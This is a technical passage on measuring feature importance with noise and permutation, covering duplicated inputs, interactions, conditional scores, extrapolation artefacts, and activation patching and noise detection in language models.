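Copies can also push an important signal down the ranking. Suppose a model averages ten copies of a signal and adds an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.2. Each copy has a weight of 0.1, so adding noise to it alone gives a score of 0.01σ². The unrelated feature scores 0.04σ² and ranks first, even though adding the same noise to all ten copies at once would give a score of σ², 25 times the unrelated feature's score.

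*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of credit in a trained forecasting model. Two of the model's inputs were equally noisy copies of the signal that determined the target. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, the losses from masking each one alone added up to only 50 per cent of the loss from masking both. The even split predicts the same figure, since 0.25 + 0.25 is half of 1.

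### A majority of three

Each copy in the even split at least has a positive score. Now suppose a model's only inputs are x1, x2 and x3, which are identical yes-or-no values, and the model outputs whichever value is in the majority. Corrupting any one input leaves the other two unchanged, so the output stays the same and all three inputs score zero, even though the model has no other source of information.

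Testing inputs in pairs exposes the problem. If a coin toss decides whether to reverse each entry, corrupting two inputs makes the model wrong 25 per cent of the time, and corrupting all three makes it wrong 50 per cent of the time. But with nine identical voting inputs, corrupting any four would have no effect, so the analyst would have to test groups of five. If the model had 100 inputs in total, there would be about 75 million such groups.

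Real data can produce milder versions of this. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites Efron's study of gene activity in prostate cancer, which showed that variables can score low when different combinations of them support the same prediction.

### Inputs that work only together

For f = x1·x2, with independent, standardised inputs and a target equal to f, noise in x1 changes the output by σε1x2. The average square of this is σ², so at σ = 1 each input scores 1. Separate noise in both inputs changes the output by

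σε1x2 + σε2x1 + σ²ε1ε2,

and the average square is 2σ² + σ⁴, or 3. The joint score exceeds the sum of the single scores by 1 because of the last term, which arises only because the inputs multiply each other. In a linear model that fits perfectly, separate noise gives a joint score exactly equal to the sum.

This comparison works only if each input gets its own noise draw. With shared noise, the model that splits its weight evenly between two copies also has a joint score (σ²) above the sum of its single scores (0.5σ²), even though it only adds its inputs.

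Shuffling x1, x2 or both raises the loss by the same amount, 2. The joint score is now smaller than the sum of the two individual scores, because shuffling either input alone already ruins the product.

### Used, necessary and sufficient

A model *uses* an input if changing that input can change the output for some values of the other inputs. An input is *necessary* if the model performs worse when the analyst corrupts only that input. It is *sufficient* if the model performs as well when the analyst corrupts all the others. The majority model uses all three voters, since any one of them would decide the answer if the other two disagreed. But the voters always agree in real data, and no single voter is necessary or sufficient.

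Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define a measure close to each of the last two ideas. For necessity, they shuffle the chosen inputs and record the rise in loss. For sufficiency, they shuffle all the inputs, restore only the chosen ones, and record the fall in loss. Columns shuffled together move as a unit, so copies remain copies. These are the results for x1 in the examples, using the error rate as the loss for the majority vote:

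| Model | Rise from shuffling x1 | Fall from restoring only x1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1, with x2 a copy | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, with x2 a copy | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Majority of three copies | 0 | 0 |
| x1·x2, independent inputs | 2 | 0 |

Any two of the three voters score 0.5 on both measures, so each pair is both necessary and sufficient.

Au and colleagues tested the measures on three groups of ten features. Groups 1 and 2 were near-copies and carried a signal U, while group 3 carried an independent signal V. The target was 2U + V plus a little noise. Shuffling either copied group raised a trained model's squared error by about 2.6, and shuffling group 3 raised it by 1.75. Restoring only one copied group lowered the error by about 6, compared with 1.8 for group 3. For a model that divides U evenly between its copies, the rise and fall in error would be 2 and 6 for each copied group, and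 2 and 2 for group 3. The necessity measure, which is based on shuffling one group, therefore makes the two signals look similar, although U accounts for four times as much of the target's variance as V.

Both measures describe one trained model, not what the task requires. The model f = x1 fails without x1, but another model could use x2 instead. *FRI* (Pfannschmidt, Goepfert and colleagues, 2019) addresses this for linear models by finding the smallest and largest weight a feature can have in any model that fits about equally well. If the smallest weight is above zero, every good model uses the feature. If only the largest is above zero, other features can replace this one. In the blood-test example, each copy's weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The method also limits the total size of the weights, which rules out models such as 11x1 − 10x2.

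### Testing groups in a hierarchy

The simplest remedy for duplicated inputs is to add noise to related inputs as a group. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a feature that determines the target and a noisy copy of that feature. As the copy became more accurate, its share of the importance grew, up to half, but the total for the pair stayed the same. Choosing the groups is difficult because 20 features can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups in all.

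Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, reduce the search by arranging the features in a tree:

1. Join related features into groups, and join those groups into larger ones, until a single group contains everything.
2. Corrupt the largest group, by shuffling its columns as a unit or by erasing them, and record the change in loss for each test row. Average over repeats if the corruption is random.
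3. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the loss rises consistently across rows.
4. If it does, test the groups directly below. Otherwise, go no further down that branch.
5. Report the *outer nodes*, which are the groups or features that pass the test but have nothing below them that passes.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. Suppose corruption changes the loss for five patients by +3, +1, −0.5, +2 and +4. The only fall has rank 1, and the rises have ranks 2 to 5. If rises and falls were equally likely, 2 of the 32 possible patterns of signs would give evidence of a rise at least this strong, so the p-value is 0.06. Lee and colleagues then adjust for the number of tests among groups with the same parent, aiming to keep false findings below 5 per cent. When a parent has two groups below it, both pass if both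 p-values are at most 0.05. Otherwise, a group passes only if its p-value is at most 0.025.

The Wilcoxon test can disagree with the noise score because it checks for a consistent rise in the loss rather than a high average. If noise raises the loss by 40 for 10 patients in 100 and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 90, the noise score is 3.9, but the test finds no rise. With enough rows, a tiny but consistent rise will pass the test. The p-values therefore shouldn't replace the scores when ranking features.

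If the three voters have a group of their own, the tree finds them, because the group passes the test, its members fail, and the group becomes an outer node. If they share a group with an unrelated feature that matters by itself, only that feature becomes an outer node and the voters are not reported. The procedure also assumes that a group matters whenever one of its members does. A model containing 10(x1 − x2) violates this assumption when x1 and x2 are copies, because shuffling one copy has a large effect but shuffling both as a unit has none.

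Lee and colleagues checked the method on simulated data with 500 yes-or-no features, 50 of which mattered. It found 72 per cent of the important features and groups when given 32 test rows, and 97.5 per cent when given 16,384. False findings averaged at most 3.6 per cent. All the features were generated independently, so this check did not test how the method handles duplicates.

Their study of a herpes virus is more relevant. They trained random forests on 65 strains to predict the severity of eye disease in mice from 547 stretches of the viral genome. The tree grouped neighbouring stretches with similar inheritance patterns, which put near-copies together. For inflammation of the eyelid, 107 of the 1,093 features and groups passed, and 40 of these were outer nodes. Six of the 40 were groups, where the method found a relevant region but couldn't narrow it down to one stretch.

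A second study used the medical records of 28,101 asthma patients and grouped the diagnoses into a tree by standard medical codes. Such a tree can put duplicate inputs in different branches. For example, a patient's asthma may appear in the coded diagnoses, the problem list and the medications, so the model can still use the others when one is erased.

Lee and colleagues also test for interactions. For each row, they take the change in output from corrupting two inputs together, subtract the changes from corrupting each one separately, and apply the Wilcoxon test to the differences. For x1·x2 with Gaussian noise, the difference is σ²ε1ε2, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test would miss the interaction even though the joint score exceeds the sum of the separate scores by 1. The test worked in their simulations because they erased features that were either 0 or 1,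 so the difference for a given pair always had the same sign.

### Sharing the credit

*Shapley values* avoid the need to choose groups. The analyst starts with every input masked, restores them one at a time, and credits each input with the resulting fall in loss. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If masking means setting an input to its mean, the even split starts with a loss of 1. Restoring either copy lowers the loss to 0.25, and restoring the other lowers it to zero. Each copy is credited with 0.75 in one order and 0.25 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

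In Zhao and colleagues' forecasting test, Shapley values recovered the missing credit. At a correlation of 0.98, the pair received 104 per cent of its joint value, with a standard deviation of 8 points. But an equal split doesn't show whether the inputs duplicate each other or act together. In the product x1·x2, restoring the first input leaves the loss at 1, and then restoring the second lowers it to zero. Averaged over both orders, each input also gets 0.5.

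### Conditional importance

Conditional importance measures what an input adds when the others are already known. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, but the association disappears among patients with similarly severe illness. Adding the complication rate to a model that already includes severity therefore improves its predictions little or not at all.

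To measure this, Strobl and colleagues shuffle a feature only among rows with similar values of the related features, using divisions of the data that the forest has already learned. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a procedure that works with any model:

1. Train a second model to predict the feature from all the others.
2. Subtract the predictions from the feature's actual values. The differences are the *residuals*.
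3. Draw residuals at random from other rows and add them to the predictions to create new values of the feature.
4. Run the original model with these new values and halve the rise in loss.

This works if the residuals are independent of the other features. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2019) instead uses *knockoffs*, artificial columns that preserve the correlations between features but omit the original column's own information about the target. The method can test single features or groups for statistical significance. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) recommend conditional shuffling as one of several alternatives to ordinary shuffling, which creates implausible combinations of values.

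Because of the halving in step 4, the score under squared error equals the rise in loss for the best possible model without that feature, provided the existing model correctly predicts the average target for each input. In the clinic, assuming normal distributions, the conditional scores are 16 for blood pressure, 14.4 for age and 0 for exposure. The corresponding noise scores were 169, 144 and 0. Most of the variation in age and blood pressure is predictable from the other columns, so removing either column and training a new model would raise the loss far less than adding noise to that column does in the existing model.

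When x2 is an exact copy of x1, the value of each determines the other. A conditional test therefore can't change either one, and both score zero in all three blood-test models. The score falls as a copy becomes more accurate. For f = x1, the score of x1 is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between x1 and x2. This gives 0.75 at ρ = 0.5, 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99, although the model uses only x1.

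Researchers disagree about whether this fall is desirable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) requires importance scores to collapse when features become redundant, and criticizes permutation importance because its scores do not. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* concludes that the answer depends on the application. In genetics, for example, high scores for a cluster of correlated markers may help researchers locate the relevant variant. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases* likewise says that giving a high score to a feature merely correlated with an influential one is "not outright wrong".

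A conditional score of zero is useful for deciding whether to stop collecting one column, but using it to choose which columns to protect from errors is risky. If the model is f = x1, its output is wrong whenever x1 is wrong, however accurate x2 is. An analyst also can't safely drop every feature that scores zero, because dropping both copies would lose all their information.

Other methods fall between the two extremes. *Relative Feature Importance* lets the analyst choose which other features to treat as known. In the model f = x1, x1 scores zero if x2 is treated as known and keeps its full score otherwise. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) adds an adjustable threshold that moves the forest's scores towards either the conditional or the ordinary version.

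### MCIR and the near-duplicate test

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, measure a feature's unique information relative to a few strongly related features, its *neighbours*. If H is the mutual information between the neighbours and the model's output, and U is the extra information the feature adds, the score is

2U / (2U + H).

A feature's MCIR score is 0 if the feature adds no information about the output beyond what its neighbours carry, and 1 if the neighbours carry none. If each copy of the blood test is the other's neighbour, both score 0. MCIR never runs the model on altered inputs, so models that agree on all the data get the same scores.

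One of the paper's examples has an output of x1 + 0.5x3 plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Here x2 is an imperfect copy of x1, and x1 and x2 are each other's only neighbour. The definition gives these scores:

| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is a proportion, so a feature that carries almost no information can rank first. A feature that carries a thousandth of a bit scores 1 if its neighbours carry no information, while a feature that adds a full bit to neighbours that already carry one scores only 0.67.

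For their stress test, Sengupta and colleagues simulated household electricity use from four features: base load, heating and cooling, fridge, and solar power. They then added as many as 40 slightly noisy copies of base load and measured how much the ranking of the original four changed. This measure, the *rank shift*, is 0 if the order stays the same and 2 if it reverses. Four features form six pairs, so each pair that changes order adds 1/3.

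| Near-copies added | MCIR | Mutual information | PCIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

PCIR is an earlier score that doesn't account for neighbours. With ten or more copies, MCIR's ranking changed least, with about one and a half of the six pairs swapping places. With five copies, plain mutual information did better. The sizes of the scores were less stable. With 40 copies, MCIR's scores had drifted by 0.61, almost the same as mutual information's, while PCIR's had drifted by 0.29.

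The mutual information between base load and the output doesn't depend on any other column, so adding copies can't change it unless the output also changes. The jump from 0 to 1.33 therefore suggests that the model behaved differently once it had the extra columns, and the test may partly measure that difference. It also isn't clear that a small rank shift is a success for MCIR. Every near-copy reduces the unique information in base load, so a score designed to measure that information should fall. If base load fell from first place to last, the rank shift would be 1.

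MCIR's rankings also depend on how the analyst estimates the information. On the household data, two estimators produced top-ten lists with an average overlap of 0.40, measured as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two random top-ten lists drawn from the 20 features would typically overlap by about 0.33. The default estimator reduces every relationship to correlations between ranks. When the output is the product x1·x2, neither input is correlated with it, so this estimator would give both a score of about zero, although the noise test gives each a score of 1.

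## When the noise takes the model outside its training data

Adding noise to only one of two duplicated inputs also creates rows unlike any that the model saw in training. Suppose a model has learned

f = x1 + 10(x2 − x3)².

The features x1 and x2 are independent and standard normal, x3 equals x2 in every row of the training data, and the target is x1. On real rows the last term is always zero, so the model predicts the target perfectly. Adding noise to x2 alone changes the last term to 10σ²ε². The average of ε⁴ is 3, so the noise score of x2 is 300σ⁴, while the score of x1 is σ².

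| σ | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.058 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 300 |

At σ = 1, x2 outscores x1 by 300 to 1, and x1 ranks first only below about σ = 0.058. Because x2 is unrelated to the target, its whole score is an *artefact*, a change in performance caused by the unfamiliarity of the noised input rather than by a loss of information. Other ways of corrupting the column also rank x2 first. Shuffling gives x1 and x2 scores of 2 and 1,200, and setting each feature to its mean gives 1 and 300.

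As with the duplicated blood test, many formulas fit the training rows equally well, so the coefficient of 10 depends on chance details such as the random starting weights. If a second training run produced a coefficient of 0.1, the score of x2 at σ = 1 would fall from 300 to 0.03.

### The extrapolation argument

Hooker and Mentch, with Zhou in a later version of their paper, argue that scores of this kind are invalid because computing them requires the model to *extrapolate*, or predict where it had little or no training data. In their example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

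They measured the effect in a simulation with ten features and a target that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only x1 and x2 were correlated, at 0.9. Linear models trained on 2,000 rows ranked x1 and x2 equal to x3, x4 and x5, as they should. Random forests and small neural networks ranked them above those three, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2.

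Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 rows in which the target depended only on x1, with x2 an irrelevant feature correlated with it. No rows paired a high x1 with a low x2, but a tree still makes a prediction there. It averages the training rows that share a branch with the new point, and these may come from either end of the data. As a result, changing x2 alone changes the prediction in these empty regions. A hundred neural networks trained on such data disagreed with one another much more in the empty regions than near the data. A linear model has neither problem because it continues along the same straight line.

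Their evidence is about shuffling, and additive noise can be milder. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, and call a row extreme if the gap between them is more than three times the gap's usual standard deviation.

| Operation on one feature | Extreme rows (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 22 |
| Noise, σ = 3 | 66 |
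| Shuffle | 34 |

With σ = 0.3, the test stays almost entirely among familiar rows. With σ = 3, it is worse than shuffling.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a related objection for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Tests of explanations usually delete words or replace them with a fixed value, which produces inputs unlike the training text. The model's response to these inputs can depend on its random starting weights, and people don't expect an explanation to describe that. Hase and colleagues prefer altered inputs that could have appeared in training.

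Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give other examples of impossible data, such as retired children. They also find that the conditional method that shuffles residuals can create values outside a feature's range, as it does when two features spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.95. To fix this, they convert each column to a bell curve by rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert back. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted columns are jointly normal.

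### The case for keeping such scores

A model's response to an impossible row still shows how the model behaves. The forests in Hooker and Mentch's simulation responded to the irrelevant feature in the empty corners, so their scores described the forests correctly, even though they were wrong about how the data arose.

Restricted methods also lose a guarantee that ordinary shuffling has. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that, when the measure is the squared change in output, ordinary shuffling gives a feature a score of zero only if the model doesn't depend on it. The proof covers only rows in which the other features keep real values, so shuffling can still give zero to features the model uses, as in the majority vote of three copies. As with the copied blood test, a conditional test gives x2 a score of zero in f = x1 + 10(x2 − x3)², although f depends on x2.

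*DECAF* (You, 2026) measures this kind of sensitivity separately. It compares two valid inputs while revealing both step by step from an uninformative starting point. Suppose two rows have the same x1, but one has x2 = x3 = 1 and the other has x2 = x3 = 0, and both are revealed starting from zeros. The model gives both complete rows the same output, but if x2 is revealed before x3, the two outputs differ by 10 halfway through. DECAF calls this kind of difference *fragility* because it disappears by the end. If the final outputs differ, DECAF divides the intermediate differences into *evidence*, which agrees with the final difference, and *contradiction*, which opposes it.

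In You's test of the method on 135 classifiers of forest cover types, fragility had a rank correlation of 0.97 with how often a change in a supposedly irrelevant factor altered held-out predictions in another context, compared with 0.59 for the total size of the responses. This is good evidence that fragility reflects something stable about a model. However, as You acknowledges, it does not identify artefacts, because an input near the boundary between two categories can produce the same pattern.

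I think asking whether the noised rows could occur in use mostly resolves the disagreement. If x2 and x3 are two sensors that measure the same temperature, one of them can drift, and a score of 300 is a useful warning. Errors of one standard deviation in one row per thousand raise the average loss by 0.3 if they affect x2, but by only 0.001 if they affect x1. Even an impossible row, such as one describing a pregnant man, can enter a database through a typing mistake. But for choosing which columns to collect, or for explaining the model's accuracy on correct data, the extrapolation argument is right and the score of 300 is irrelevant. A new model could predict just as well without either sensor.

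### Causal tracing in language models

The same dispute arose over *causal tracing*, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a language model stores facts. It uses noise to damage the input, and then looks for the internal component that repairs the damage:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the probability of "Paris" falls. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.
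3. Run the noised prompt again, but restore the stored activations of one component. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that component matters for the answer.

Noise this strong makes an embedding roughly three times as long as that of any ordinary word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with a corruption that produces ordinary text. They replaced the key words with others of the same kind and length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

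To test factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and the model GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the repair peaked around layer 16, much as Meng's group had reported, but with word swaps that peak nearly disappeared. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

In their other main task, a smaller model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Over 500 prompts, the model gave the right name an average probability of 0.481. Adding noise to the second "John" reduced this to 0.129. Replacing that word with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03.

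Zhang and Nanda then restored the model's *attention heads* one at a time. These are the components that move information between words. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Measured by the probability of the right name, the results were as follows, with each head written as its layer and its number within the layer:

| Corruption | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
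| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Word swap | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |

The result for head 0.10 is the most suspicious. Earlier work found that this head helps with the task by detecting that a name occurs twice, but under noise it appears to do harm. The head is in the first layer, where it receives the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely vanished.

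However, some of the disagreement comes from the measure. After a word swap, the probability of the original answer is already close to zero, so restoring a harmful head can hardly lower it. The test therefore misses head 11.10. Zhang and Nanda also used the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. By that measure, the two corruptions agree on seven heads and differ only on head 3.0.

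Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the model's mechanism is also mixed. Certain heads copy the answer from the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention, but under noise they give it 0.26 and the other name 0.21. A model that only lacked information about which name was repeated might divide its attention in the same way. In a stronger result, restoring the heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name fully repaired the answer after a word swap but only about half repaired it after noise. If the noise had only removed information about the repeated name, restoring that information should have fully repaired the answer in both cases. Some of the noise may still have reached the copying heads by other routes, and Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

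Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. When the larger model GPT-J did addition and subtraction, word swaps gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly equally sharp peaks.

The two corruptions also test different things. Swapping one landmark for another keeps the prompt about a landmark's location, so the test finds only components that distinguish between the two landmarks. Noise can also remove the information that the subject is a landmark. A component found only with noise may therefore play a real part in the computation, one that the swap left intact.

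Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend word swaps, partly because they let the researcher choose which fact to change. They reported that researchers had rarely used the noise version recently. The noise version is very sensitive to the noise level, and the model can still produce the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng's group used. Researchers still use the technique of restoring activations, as Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) did with Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia in *Stochastic Chameleons*. For noise tests on text, I would use a word swap where a suitable word exists, and otherwise bounded noise like Noiser's.

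### Language models can recognise the noise

In April 2026, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero reported in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* that language models can detect noise added to their activations. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, added Gaussian noise to the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. Guessing would be correct half the time. With enough noise, every model answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time or more, and most reached 100 per cent.

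The noise might have made the models favour the noised sentence whatever the question. To check, the group added noise to one of two sentences and asked questions such as which one was about animals. Every model had a range of noise levels at which it could locate the noise and still answered at least 95 per cent of these questions correctly. The upper end of that range varied from 0.004 for one model to 0.27 for another, so a noise level that is harmless in one model can severely disrupt another.

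The models could also detect noise in a single sentence, without a clean version for comparison. No model reported a perturbation more than 12.6 per cent of the time when the sentence was clean, and most reported one at least 95.9 per cent of the time at the top of the noise range. For most models, the group ruled out the explanation that the models were only detecting that noised sentences seemed less probable. One model, Qwen3-32B, could also partly distinguish noise from *dropout*, which sets random activations to zero.

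At these levels the sentences kept their meaning, so the noise removed little information, but it added a signal that the model could use in its answer. A change in a model's output under noise may therefore be partly a response to the noise itself, not only to the loss of information.

How much this affects a noise ranking is unclear. Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to the outputs of components inside the model, not to the word embeddings, and asked the models about the noise directly. Their results on animal questions are somewhat reassuring, because ordinary answers hardly changed at noise levels that the models could detect. One simple control is to insert an irrelevant sentence into each prompt and add noise to its words. Those words don't help with the answer, so a rise in loss would have to be an artefact.

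### Estimating how much of a score is artefact

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, estimated the size of the artefacts by comparing two orders of removing pixels from ImageNet photographs. Using rankings of the pixels by importance, they blurred a growing share of each photograph, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important, and recorded the accuracy of the network ResNet-50 at each step.

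Let F be the accumulated loss of accuracy with the most important pixels first, and U the loss with the least important first. Each is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artefacts:

F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A.

If losing information never helps the model, U_A can't be larger than U. Blurring unimportant pixels does little damage, so this limit is low. But the artefacts may be stronger when the blur covers important pixels, which often lie close together. To allow for this, Brocki and Chung repeated the test with each photograph's ranking replaced by that of another photograph, shifted at random. The borrowed ranking says nothing about which pixels matter, so any difference between its two losses, F′ and U′, should come from artefacts alone. This gives

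F_A ≤ U + (F′ − U′).

With up to 20 per cent of the pixels blurred, the results, multiplied by 100, were:

| Ranking method | F | Artefacts, at most | Lost information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 to 6.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 |
| Random order | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

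None of the ranges overlap, so artefacts can't explain the order of the methods. But with up to 40 per cent blurred, the ranges for the two versions of SmoothGrad overlap.

These limits hold only if the artefacts are general effects of blurring that don't depend on exactly which pixels the ranking selects. That is plausible for photographs but false for f = x1 + 10(x2 − x3)². At σ = 1, noise in the lowest-ranked feature, x1, raises the loss by 1, while noise in x2 raises it by 300, all of it artefact. If we used the increase from x1 as the limit on artefacts, the limit would be 300 times too small. The study also used blur, so its figures don't carry over to Gaussian noise.

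Two simpler checks suit tables of data. The first is to increase σ and see how fast each score grows. A tenfold increase usually multiplies a score by 100, but in the example it multiplies the score of x2 by 10,000. Growth much faster than σ² means that the model responds little near the real values and strongly farther away. A correct model can also do this, so such growth is a reason to investigate, not proof of an artefact. The second check is to train several models from different random starts. If they perform equally well but give a feature very different scores, the data don't determine those scores. Duplicated inputs can also cause such differences, and the check is less useful for random forests, which tend to extrapolate in the same wrong way each time.

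### Training on perturbed data

Another approach is to include altered inputs in the training data. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, trained image networks on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures with random pixels and squares set to zero. They then evaluated rankings by setting pixels to zero in the same way. This requires training only once, whereas ROAR, a test that deletes features and retrains, requires a new model for each fraction of features deleted.

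Accuracy fell slightly, from 93.0 to 92.7 per cent on the small images of CIFAR-10, from 76.2 to 74.7 on ImageNet, and from 83.5 to 81.5 on Food101, a set of food photographs. The evaluation results changed much more, as measured by the area between the two removal curves for Food101. A larger area means a better ranking, and a random ranking gets zero.

| Ranking method | Ordinary training | Training with masked pictures |
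| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated gradients, size only | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

The signed methods distinguish pixels that support the predicted category from pixels that count against it. Removing the pixels that counted against the category should raise its score, and at first it did in the specially trained network, but in the ordinary network the score fell immediately. Brocki and Chung conclude that artefacts had hidden how useful the signs are.

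That may be right, but the two columns show results for different networks, and the researchers computed the pixel rankings separately for each one. The new training could also have changed how the network uses the pixels.

Such a change can be large, as two small models show. If the analyst trains f = x1 + c(x2 − x3)² with noise in x2, any value of c other than zero raises the loss, so c falls to zero. This removes the artefact, but the old model, with its coefficient of 10, may still be in use. In the duplicated blood test example, the original model relies on x1 alone. Training with separate noise of σ = 1 in both columns gives each a weight of one third, so the two features tie, and the loss on clean data rises from zero to 0.11. Someone who wants to explain the original model would get the wrong ranking from the new one. Retraining with noise suits a developer who is willing to deploy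 the retrained model and can then test it with the kind of noise used in training.

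## Checking a ranking against a known answer

Since nobody knows the right ranking for most real models, the strongest check is to try the method on a case with a known answer:

1. Write a formula for the target that uses some features and leaves others out.
2. Draw feature values at random and compute the targets, usually adding some random error.
3. Train a model on these rows, or use the formula itself as the model.
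4. Rank the features without consulting the formula.
5. Compare this ranking with the formula's, and repeat with fresh data, since a single match could be luck.

The known answer has to be correct for the operation being tested. For x1 + 0.3 sin(20 x2), the ranking of x1 and x2 reverses at about σ = 0.3, so the correct ranking at σ = 0.1 is the opposite of the correct ranking at σ = 1.

### Measuring the agreement

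*Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's true rank and its estimated one. *Kendall's rank correlation* is the number of feature pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

| Estimated order | Spearman | Kendall | Share of the true top two found |
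| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A B D C E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A C B D E | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| E B C D A | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses Kendall's measure for individual rankings, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and Spearman's for broad trends.

Rank correlation works poorly when most features are irrelevant, because irrelevant features have no correct order among themselves. In that case, the usual measure is the share of the k planted relevant features that rank in the top k. A random ranking of 103 features, 3 of them relevant, would score 0.03 on average. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) also measures the share of total attribution that falls on irrelevant features. In two of its datasets, 15 of the 20 features are noise, so a method that spread its scores evenly would put 75 per cent of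 the attribution on them.

### What the data contain and what the model learned

A formula determines what the data contain, but a model trained on the data may have learned something else. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, trained decision trees and random forests on simulated data with two features. One target, XOR, depends equally on both features, while the other, NOT, depends only on x1. The table shows each feature's share of the total importance under a standard measure for trees, which adds up how well the feature's splits separate the categories.

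| Target | Correlation of x1 and x2 | Model | Accuracy (%) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | 0 | Tree | 100 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| XOR | 0 | Forest | 85 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| NOT | 1 | Tree | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| NOT | 1 | Forest | 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the forest predicts perfectly, using x1 for some splits and a duplicate of x1 for others. If a noise test gave both columns similar scores, the scores would be correct for the forest but not for the formula, which doesn't use the duplicate.

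Shares also don't show how little a model has learned, because they always add up to 1. When Ayad and colleagues made the labels random, x2 had a share of 1.0 in one tree, although the tree's accuracy was only 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A noise score in percentage points of accuracy could hardly have exceeded 8 for that tree.

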